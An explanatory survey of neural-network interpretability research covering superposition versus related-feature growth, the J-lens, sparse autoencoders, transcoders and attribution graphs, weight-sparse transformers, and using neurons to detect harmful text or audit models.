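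One can also easily find something that any two groups of pictures have in common. A fair test would compare how well "V shape" and the list "cat faces, car fronts and cat legs" predict the neuron's activation on new images. Researchers could draw plain Vs with no fur or metal, as Cammarata and his co-authors drew curves for the curve detectors. They could also try a cat with a round face and a car with a flat front. The list predicts strong activations for that cat and car, but "V shape" doesn't.

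#### Overflowing layers

The last layer of InceptionV1 was the least interpretable, and researchers could easily interpret almost none of its neurons. Cammarata blames the model's architecture, which he says made the later layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same training data, using improvements others had since developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained model, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret.

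If the neurons had responded to unrelated inputs because there were too few of them, improving the architecture without adding neurons shouldn't have made them so much easier to interpret. The result is therefore strong evidence against superposition as the main explanation for that layer. It depends on what counts as easy to interpret, but the difference between the old and new versions of the layer is so large that a stricter standard probably wouldn't erase it.

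Cammarata also trained versions of the model across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller versions didn't combine unrelated things in one neuron. In those versions a single neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger ones separate neurons responded to particular kinds.

Leiphone describes an even harsher test on layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors. Cammarata reduced this layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information couldn't bypass the ten neurons. All ten were interpretable but broad. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for different orientations, and two neurons for circles replaced a larger family.

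This is the opposite of what "packing unrelated features together" suggests, but the superposition hypothesis can accommodate some of it. Curves at different orientations tend to occur in the same images, and in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that occurred together sometimes merged into one when there were too few dimensions to represent them separately. The conflict would be sharpest for rare, unrelated features, which are more common in late layers and in language models than among curves and circles.

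#### Neurons that grow

Cammarata attributes most polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and, during training, adds others close to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. The idea first appeared in a 2021 paper he co-wrote on neurons that respond to both pictures and words, before he had watched neurons develop during training.

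Leiphone gives a longer chain from an image model. A neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers also comes to respond to other yellow things, round things and dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually to green broccoli.

Cammarata argues that if superposition packs features together only because they don't interfere, the network could have used many other groupings, so learning that broccoli and rapeseed share a neuron reveals almost nothing. If the neuron instead grew from detecting one to detecting the other, the grouping reflects a connection in what the network learned. He also retrained the original InceptionV1, followed the least legible neurons he could find, and reports that they too grew to respond to reasonably related features.

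As the broccoli example also shows, a chain with enough steps can connect almost anything, especially if each step may use colour, shape or setting. The neuron's history during training is much better evidence than the chain. If the neuron responds to "iy" in an early saved copy of the network, "diy" in a later one and "do it yourself" in one later still, the researcher isn't inventing the connection afterwards.

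A neuron that grew in this way can still complicate circuits research. A weight from the "iy" neuron may be useful for spelling in one context and for home repairs in another, even if the path between the two makes sense. Cammarata argues that such a neuron can be studied directly because its meanings are few and related.

#### The figures for language models

The older figures for language models were very low. One was the 1.7% from the OpenAI project. Cammarata also recalls that Bricken and colleagues scored the neurons in their small model from 0 to 14, and that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

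Cammarata's preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B give these estimates for neuron poles, counting the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately:

| Kind of pole | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2 to 4% |

He reports similar results for much larger models such as Kimi K3, and says dense and mixture-of-experts models look roughly alike. In smaller sets that he examined more closely, about 97% of poles weren't arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations.

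Cammarata himself warns against relying on the exact numbers, which depend on the cutoff below which the audit ignores an activation. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats. The numbers also depend on whether, for example, the same idiom in two languages counts as one thing. Some apparent second roles were errors made by the tool. The unrelated roles it reported for the Titanic neuron were often cases where "boat" was the next word, which the tool missed because it examined only earlier text.

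If the same 2 to 4% share applied to Qwen3-8B, which has 884,736 poles, roughly 18,000 to 35,000 poles would remain unexplained. The audits were preliminary, and the later paper by Tigges and colleagues, which reports measurements on another Qwen model, is better evidence that most neurons have few functions.

### Judging a neuron by what it adds

In November 2026, a month after Cammarata's essay, Shone and Dunlap released a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same time, rather than how many kinds of input activate it.

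That requires a way to read a neuron's output vector. The simplest method is to project the vector onto the vocabulary, but this misses whatever later layers do with it. Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this lens to find the concepts a model is ready to put into words.

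A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it describes how a slight change to the residual stream at one layer changes the stream near the end of the model. These rates vary with the text, so the J-lens averages the matrices from a large number of token positions. This gives one fixed matrix J for each layer. In simplified form, the score for token t is

J-lens score = u_t · (J w_out)

Here w_out and u_t are the same vectors as in the ordinary projection, and the score would equal that projection if J left every vector unchanged.

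Suppose an early neuron's output vector has a dot product of zero with the vector for "John", so the ordinary projection gives a score of zero. If later layers usually turn one unit of that output into 0.3 units in the direction of "John", the J-lens gives a score of 0.3.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients to the average, which corrupt the J-lens. Their improved version sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Each version applies the same matrix in every context, so neither can show when a neuron's output has different effects in, for example, legal text and computer code.

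#### The 1% result

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed push on the model's output that applies only in certain contexts. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The "John" neuron counts as having one output concept, even though its inputs are unrelated.

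If this holds generally, weights become much easier to interpret. If the first of two connected neurons adds only one concept, whatever activates it, the 25 possible connections drop to five, one for each thing that activates the second neuron.

It doesn't establish what 4e:55 responds to, since unrelated inputs can activate a neuron that has a single effect. Shone and Dunlap's definition is also easier to satisfy than it may seem. A neuron that adds "cat" when its activation is positive and "car" when it is negative never adds both at once, so it wouldn't count.

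The J-lens may also miss some second concepts. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the representations a model can put into words are a small, privileged set, and that a much larger share of its processing is automatic. A neuron could add the concept "John" along with a grammatical signal that the model uses but can't easily express as a word. The 1% figure is good evidence that neurons rarely combine two concepts that have names, but weaker evidence against combinations like this one.

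Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' output vectors to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Researchers can therefore compare neurons in different layers directly, at least by their outputs. Earlier work had suggested that representations change between layers, in which case researchers would need a new dictionary for each layer.

None of this rules out superposition in the residual stream. By halfway through a large model, far more neurons have written to the stream than it has dimensions. If most of them add their own concept, their output vectors can't all be at right angles to each other, so many of these concepts must overlap. The case for this overlap would be stronger if each neuron responded to only one concept. Cammarata's argument about InceptionV1 doesn't apply here, because that network has no residual stream.

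### The reactions to Cammarata's essay

One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. *Media Monitor* also summarises three critical responses.

Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. The first complaint was fair for the October language-model figures, which came from preliminary audits. It is less fair for the retrained image models, where Cammarata changed the architecture and compared the results. A November paper by Tigges and colleagues partly answered it for language models. The second complaint applies whether or not the neurons are clean, because a researcher who can read every neuron still has to work out how they produce an answer.

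Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90% figure, which is the share of poles with a recognisable job, because Hilton is describing the workings of the whole model, including the connections. Two neighbouring MLP layers in Qwen3-8B have 12,288 neurons each, so there are about 151 million pairs between them. Someone could label every neuron accurately and still know almost nothing about which pairs matter on which inputs.

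Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. His view is compatible with most of Cammarata's findings. Researchers who expected to need a trained dictionary before studying a model can skip that step if its neurons are clean. Clean neurons also help them find circuits, deal with backup components and check that explanations hold on new inputs, but don't complete any of these tasks.

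Cammarata conceded some of this. According to *Media Monitor*, he said some people had taken his claims too far, the good news was limited and not a full solution, and it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also said the message offered hope to a safety community short of optimism, and that technical results on modern language models would follow soon.

The concession about combinations matters because superposition is a claim about them. The essay's case against superposition is only as strong as the evidence that networks make little use of combinations of neurons. For InceptionV1, Cammarata's evidence is the retrained models and the absence of neurons that read the car feature. The language-model audits examined neurons one at a time, so they could miss cases where a neuron with one clear job also takes part in a combination that has a different one.

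According to Leiphone, Cammarata said that his approach would work on future architectures and that better models are easier to interpret. He may be right about individual neurons, but the rising number of neurons per token in the study by inneratom-ai suggests that models as a whole may become harder to follow.

### Measurements that would separate the explanations

Counting the neurons that appear to respond to only one concept won't settle the dispute, because the count depends heavily on what the researcher accepts as one concept. However, superposition and growth into neighbouring meanings predict different results for other measurements.

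| Measurement | Superposition | Growth into neighbouring meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Later neurons that recover a feature from a combination of earlier ones | Common | Rare |
| How related the concepts in one neuron are, compared with random pairs | No more related | Clearly more related |
| The concepts that share a neuron after training again from new random weights | Mostly different pairs | Often similar pairs |
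| Neurons in a narrower layer | More unrelated concepts | Broader versions of one concept |

The comparison with random pairs would deal with the broccoli problem. Judges, human or AI, would rate how closely two concepts are related without knowing whether they came from the same neuron or from two neurons picked at random. If the judges also found plausible connections in most of the random pairs, the connections within neurons would mean little.

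Retraining the network also tests whether a pairing is arbitrary. If rapeseed and broccoli share a neuron in one run but not in the next ten, their pairing was probably arbitrary, whether it came from a shortage of neurons or from the starting weights. Widening the layer would help distinguish these causes, because superposition should fade as the shortage ends, while mixing caused by the starting weights can persist even when the layer has spare neurons.

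Researchers can distinguish superposition from rotated features by using inputs that contain two features at once. In the triangle, each readout falls from 1 to 0.5 when a second feature becomes active. With two features at 45 degrees to the neurons, both readouts stay at 1. If researchers suspect that a layer stores "cat" and "car" in overlapping directions, they could show the network a cat sitting on a car and measure whether later layers detect each one less strongly than when it appears alone. They would need to control for the cat hiding part of the car.

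## Choosing the units: neurons, learned features or a sparsely trained network

Researchers who want to trace a circuit have to choose units while the dispute over superposition is still unresolved. They can use the model's own neurons, train a second network to find other units, or train a new model with so few connections that a person can follow them.

### Training a dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder approximates a layer's activations x by x′, the sum of a constant vector b and a few dictionary directions. It first computes how active each dictionary entry is:

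f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

Training adjusts the matrix E, the constants b and c, and the directions, which all have length 1, to reduce

loss = |x − x′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

An entry becomes active only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than the penalty it adds in the second term, so a larger λ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction.

Bricken and colleagues established sparse autoencoders as a way to find features in language models in 2023, although other groups had been working on the approach independently. They had also tried more powerful ways of learning a dictionary of features, but worried that these might recover features the model couldn't access. A sparse autoencoder is built much like an MLP block, so it should be about as good as the model at separating overlapping features. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on activations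 from the same 512 neurons. Some entries stopped responding to anything during training, so they periodically reset these to match activations the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

They also looked for a single measure of a dictionary's quality, like test loss for most networks, but didn't find a satisfactory one. A dictionary with low loss reconstructs activations accurately from a few entries at a time, but those entries may not mean anything. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also produce features whose descriptions score highly.

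### Error, splitting and absorption

A circuit made of dictionary entries leaves out anything the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The penalty itself causes some of this error. Suppose an input contains one feature with a strength of 1, and the penalty weight λ is 0.2. If the dictionary gives the feature an activation of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + 0.2f. This is lowest at f = 0.9, so the reconstruction is 10% too weak even though the dictionary has exactly the right direction.

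A larger dictionary usually reduces the error but also tends to split one feature into several narrower ones. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". A learned feature for saying "during" should have been active on all twelve, but each feature they found was active on only some. The features became less general as the dictionary grew.

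Absorption is a related problem in which a narrow feature takes over part of a broader one. Suppose a layer has one direction for US cities and another for New York, at right angles, and both have a strength of 1 when the text mentions New York. Two separate entries would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the total that λ multiplies. A single entry pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same activations and adds only 1.41. The autoencoder may therefore learn a combined entry for New York, and its "US city" entry then responds to every US city except New York.

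Splitting can distort a circuit. If a model uses its city direction to work out that New York and Chicago are in the same country, a circuit made of the split features will seem to use different mechanisms for the two cities. Ameisen and colleagues group similar features by hand to deal with this, which takes a lot of work, and they acknowledge that it probably loses information.

### Replacing the MLP block

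A dictionary for one layer doesn't show how its features produce the features of the next layer. Each feature usually combines many neurons, and each neuron applies its own nonlinear function, so the effect of one feature on another depends on whatever else is active.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this with transcoders. A transcoder also has a large dictionary and few active entries, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of reconstructing a single set of activations. It can therefore stand in for the whole block. If e is the direction that activates an entry and d is the direction it adds to the residual stream, the direct effect of feature s on a later feature t at the same position is, ignoring normalisation,

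effect = activation of s × (d_s · e_t)

Suppose d_s · e_t is 0.3. If s has an activation of 2, it adds 0.6 to the input of t, and if s is inactive, it adds nothing. The 0.3 is the same on every prompt, so researchers can compute it from the weights. In models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and how easily people could interpret the features.

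Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained these with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the largest transcoder in place of its MLP blocks, the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original about half the time. The test excluded easy tokens by using only those the original had predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, but half is still low for a replacement meant to explain the original.

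### Attribution graphs

To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct the replacement until it matches the original model exactly, then trace the answer back through it:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its attention weights and the sizes that normalisation divides by.
2. They run the replacement with these values fixed. At each layer and position, they add whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, as a separate error node.
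3. They compute the effect of each active feature, input token and error node on later features and on the output. The effects on a feature add up to its total input.
4. They remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.

The result is an attribution graph. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path goes through features for outputting the first letter of its starting word in the right place, and all three lead to a feature for outputting "DAG".

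Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The graph for another acronym had 236 nodes with light pruning and 55 with the default setting, and its completeness score fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Completeness here means the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features rather than errors, weighted by importance.

The corrected replacement always gives the same output as the original model, because the error nodes supply whatever the features miss. This match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had caused the refusal.

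Fixing the attention weights hides another part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended and offered three dates, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right date, because that step affected the attention weights.

#### When the replacement works differently

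Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error can use a different mechanism from the original model. Suppose the first MLP block reads X and writes Y, and the second reads Y and writes Z. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both outputs with a single feature that reads X and writes Y at the first layer and Z at the second. This needs one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity penalty favours it. If Y is deleted between the layers, the original model no longer writes Z, but the transcoder still does.

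| | First block's output | Second block's output | Second block's output after deleting Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Y | Z | Nothing |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Y | Z | Z |

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this problem in a small artificial model with a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that gave the same result.

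Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced it to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction shown in the longer one, where Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two kinds then reinforced each other.

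They therefore test their graphs by changing features in the original model. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the first feature. They also compared how the original model and the corrected replacement respond to the same change. One layer later, the directions of the two responses had an average similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical. The differences grew considerably over later layers, so a graph is more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

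### Using the model's own neurons

Neurons need no dictionary, so they have no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues argue that the supposed main drawback of neurons, that their circuits are far too large, came in large part from measuring the wrong thing.

Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP block's output as the neuron baseline. The block computes this output by multiplying each neuron's activation by that neuron's output vector and adding up the results. An output vector usually has thousands of nonzero coordinates, so a single active neuron looks like thousands of weakly active units. Arora and colleagues measured the activations before this step, when each neuron still has a separate value.

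They compared the two on Llama 3.1 8B, using their four sentence templates for subject-verb agreement:

| Start of the sentence | Verb the model should choose |
|---|---|
| The parents | are |
| The athlete that the managers | like |
| The athlete that the managers like | does |
| The secretaries near the cars | have |

Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of MLP outputs at similar faithfulness and completeness. With integrated gradients, the activation circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. RelP, the single-pass scoring method, eliminated this difference in size. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

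The sparse autoencoders in this comparison came from Llama Scope, a public collection, and covered MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. Their circuits could include the reconstruction error as a unit. This made the test easier for the autoencoders, because the error can carry information that no feature describes. Arora and colleagues report that tests on two Gemma models support the same conclusion.

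A person could read descriptions of all 200 neurons in an afternoon, but a circuit needed roughly 100,000 edges between neurons to exceed 80% faithfulness, too many for anyone to read.

Subject-verb agreement is also an easy case for any method because the contrast isolates a single grammatical property. Circuit size doesn't show whether the units are readable. A second experiment by Arora and colleagues addresses this more directly.

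#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model can first identify the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin. Anthropic researchers used cross-layer transcoders to find both steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues later looked for them in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

Their search selected 257 neurons, each with an attribution score of at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They then picked 23 neurons with particularly meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". To test a group, they multiplied its neurons' activations by a chosen factor. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model still named a state capital, but of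 a different state.

Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state (for example, from "Austin" to "Texas") for most of 50 questions about state capitals.

The six groups match the ones from Claude, even though both the model and the units were different. Arora and colleagues knew the earlier groups when they chose the 23 neurons by hand, which makes the match weaker evidence. The other 234 neurons also had high scores, and changing the groups doesn't show that the model could answer without those 234. But these experiments show that the intermediate step is visible in single neurons, without a dictionary.

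Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They call for better ways to group and describe neurons, and report that their later system, ADAG, automates much of the grouping and describing.

#### Which comparison is fair?

The two groups' results seem to conflict. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder did much better than neurons on all their measures. But they had set neurons to zero if their activation was below a chosen threshold, because strongly active neurons are easier to interpret. This discards a weakly active neuron even if it has a large effect on the answer. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their effect instead, and point out that *Circuit Tracing* doesn't report what happens when only the transcoders are replaced with neurons.

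The goals also differed. A transcoder is meant to replace the MLP blocks on any text, whereas an agreement circuit only has to reproduce a preference between two verbs. Neurons could easily be good enough for the agreement task and much worse for the transcoder's task.

### Changing the activation function

Researchers who train a new model can try to make its neurons readable from the start. An early attempt, by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the MLP's usual nonlinear function with one in which neurons compete:

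SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^xᵢ / (e^x₁ + e^x₂ + …)

The fraction is each neuron's share of the total, so strong inputs suppress weak ones.

| Inputs to four neurons | Activations |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.79, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |

A feature that uses one neuron keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of it. This favors giving important features their own neurons.

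Elhage and colleagues had people spend a minute or two looking at passages that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model it came from. The raters looked for one explanation that covered at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of the SoLU neurons, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. In a 64-layer model with 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%.

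On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary one 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step after SoLU restored the lost performance, but probably also removed part of the benefit. Normalisation scales small activations back up, so a feature spread over many neurons can still pass through even though SoLU has made it hard to see. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU may have made some features clearer by hiding others. They later also became more pessimistic about their test, because a neuron can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active.

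Bricken and colleagues then gave a reason sparse activations alone might never produce clean neurons. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each text contains one of four equally common features, A, B, C or D. Each feature determines a different next token.

| When the neuron is on | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Only for A | ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82 |
| For A and B | ln 2 = 0.69 |

In the first case, the model predicts perfectly when the input is A but otherwise has to split its prediction among three tokens. In the second, it always splits its prediction between two. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though there is no superposition. An autoencoder has less of this problem because it is trained to reduce reconstruction error rather than next-token prediction error.

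### Removing the connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made the weights sparse instead. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron with only a few incoming and outgoing connections has less opportunity to combine unrelated features.

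They then tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searched for the smallest set of units that could perform it with every other unit fixed at its average value. At the same level of performance, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary (dense) model that predicted code equally well. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance on the tasks, so they were necessary as well as sufficient.

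The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges, and each edge is a single weight. It works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP block read the opening mark. One has a positive activation for either kind of mark. The other has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark.

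Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. In a list of 40 tokens, the same two brackets give an average of only 0.05, so we would expect the model to mistakenly close only one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model made this mistake on long lists, as did dense models of similar ability.

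Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Some units in the more complex circuits still had several roles.

They also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quote rather than a double one. This result is preliminary, and like a transcoder, the sparse model could match the dense model's activations while computing them differently.

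#### What the pruning can get wrong

In February 2026, Drori's *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the main experiment on simple stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the result on the third was weaker. But the circuits didn't always reflect what the full model was doing.

Drori used the pruning algorithm to search for a circuit that wrote "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, a task the model had no reason to have learned. The algorithm still found a circuit, with about 30 nodes and more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can apparently create a behaviour by removing the parts of the model that would have prevented it.

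In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him". The two people in the training sentences always had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by ignoring Leo and choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to Mia's. Many of the pruned circuits did this, and they failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the full model was right 81% of the time.

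Drori blames the pruning rather than the sparse training. Drori's experiments also set the deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori notes that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. A commenter on the post suggests ablating random or deliberately difficult subsets of the units outside the circuit, instead of all of them at once, so that the circuit can't depend on one convenient combination of deletions. The commenter suspects that some recent neuron circuits have the same flaw but hasn't checked. The risk is probably lower for circuits like those of Arora and colleagues, whose search ranks neurons by estimated effect and doesn't directly train the set of deletions to give the right answer.

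*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines individual weights rather than task circuits. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which isn't true of dense models. This supports sparse training, whatever faults the pruning has.

### Tests with people

Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with learned features by having one author rate 162 of them, and the features scored much higher. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, ran a much larger comparison on two image networks, with 481 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that didn't, and then chose which of two new images also activated it, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

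| Experiment | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with similar objects in both sets | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with similar objects in both sets | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second and third experiments made it harder to succeed just by noticing that one set contained monkeys and the other didn't. For ResNet50, this change nearly doubled the advantage of the learned features. People also did better on learned features from deeper layers, while their scores on neurons did not clearly improve with depth.

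The choice of units even affected which network seemed easier to interpret. People found the two networks about equally interpretable when they judged neurons, but found ResNet50 more interpretable when they judged learned features.

These features came from matrix factorisation, an older and simpler method than a sparse autoencoder. For each neuron, Colin and colleagues took the 300 images that activated it most, learned ten features from the layer's activations on those images, and tested the feature that was most often the strongest. That feature covers only part of what activates the neuron, so its images look more alike, as we would expect. To explain the whole neuron, someone would have to understand several such features. The result is good evidence that learned features are easier to recognise one at a time, but not that they make a whole layer easier to explain.

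*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compares neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier. The first principal component is the direction in which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. In one layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance, while the same share took 2,782 neurons. In most layers, removing the top components also reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons. In a separate test, 22 people saw two visualisations of each component or neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled, and had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right. On average, they did better with components than with neurons.

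The gap between 42 and 2,782 comes mostly from many neurons varying together. If two neurons always had the same activation, one component would describe both, whatever they responded to. Principal components must also be at right angles to each other, so they can't separate features in superposition, and the direction with the most variance may well combine several features. Principal components are a good way to summarise a layer, but a doubtful choice for the nodes of a circuit.

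### Matching the units to the question

For a narrow question about an existing model, such as why it writes "are" instead of "is", it makes sense to try neurons first. They require no extra training, and comparing a contrast pair rules out most of the irrelevant ones. An explanation in terms of neurons also applies directly to the model people use, so nobody has to show that a replacement works the same way.

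Learned features are more useful for exploring a prompt when the researcher doesn't yet know what to compare. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had only 88 active features per token on average, whereas the earlier study of neurons in open models found that even the smallest model needed thousands of neurons per token to predict text nearly as well as before. The figures come from different models, with very different amounts of error allowed, but they suggest why a graph of features can be easier to explore. The computation needed for training also matters less when many people share the result. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes a public library for making attribution graphs of popular open models. A researcher can use such a graph to guess that a model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, then test this by patching the original model.

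A sparsely trained network is the best choice for learning what a complete algorithm inside a transformer can look like, down to the individual weights. It can explain a particular dense model only if that model uses the same algorithm, as the bracket-counting mistakes suggest dense models sometimes do. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) tries to get sparse units without retraining, by factorising an existing model's weights.

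## Using a circuit or neuron to predict, steer and audit a model

A correct explanation of a neuron should let researchers predict results that they didn't use to develop it. It should help them identify new text of the kind the neuron responds to, predict what the model will do when they increase the neuron's activation, and notice what further training has changed. These uses also test the explanation, as long as researchers compare the results with those of a simpler method.

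| Use | What the researcher does | Simple baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Flags text that strongly activates the neuron | Searching for keywords or for similar text |
| Steering | Adds the neuron's output vector to the residual stream | Adding a random vector of the same length |
| Auditing | Compares the neurons of a model before and after fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) | Questioning the fine-tuned model without looking inside it |

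The baselines rule out trivial explanations for success. For example, a neuron that responds only to the word "bomb" would flag plenty of dangerous text, but it would do no better than a search for that word.

Shone and Dunlap tried using neurons to predict, steer and audit open models. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and the J-lens readings of their output vectors. This required no labelled examples or extra training, whereas sparse autoencoders, probes and most steering vectors need one or the other.

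### Detecting a kind of text

A common measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it scores a random harmful passage higher than a random harmless one. Suppose a neuron's activations are 5, 3 and 1 on three harmful passages and 2, 0 and 0 on three harmless ones. The harmful passage has the higher activation in eight of the nine harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5.

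Shone and Dunlap's neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their advantage over keyword search suggests that they respond to more than particular words. The comparison with classifiers is less informative, because a classifier can combine thousands of units and fit the peculiarities of one dataset, while a neuron chosen by its description is used unchanged. A detector that needs no labels is most useful for new kinds of misuse, before anyone has collected examples.

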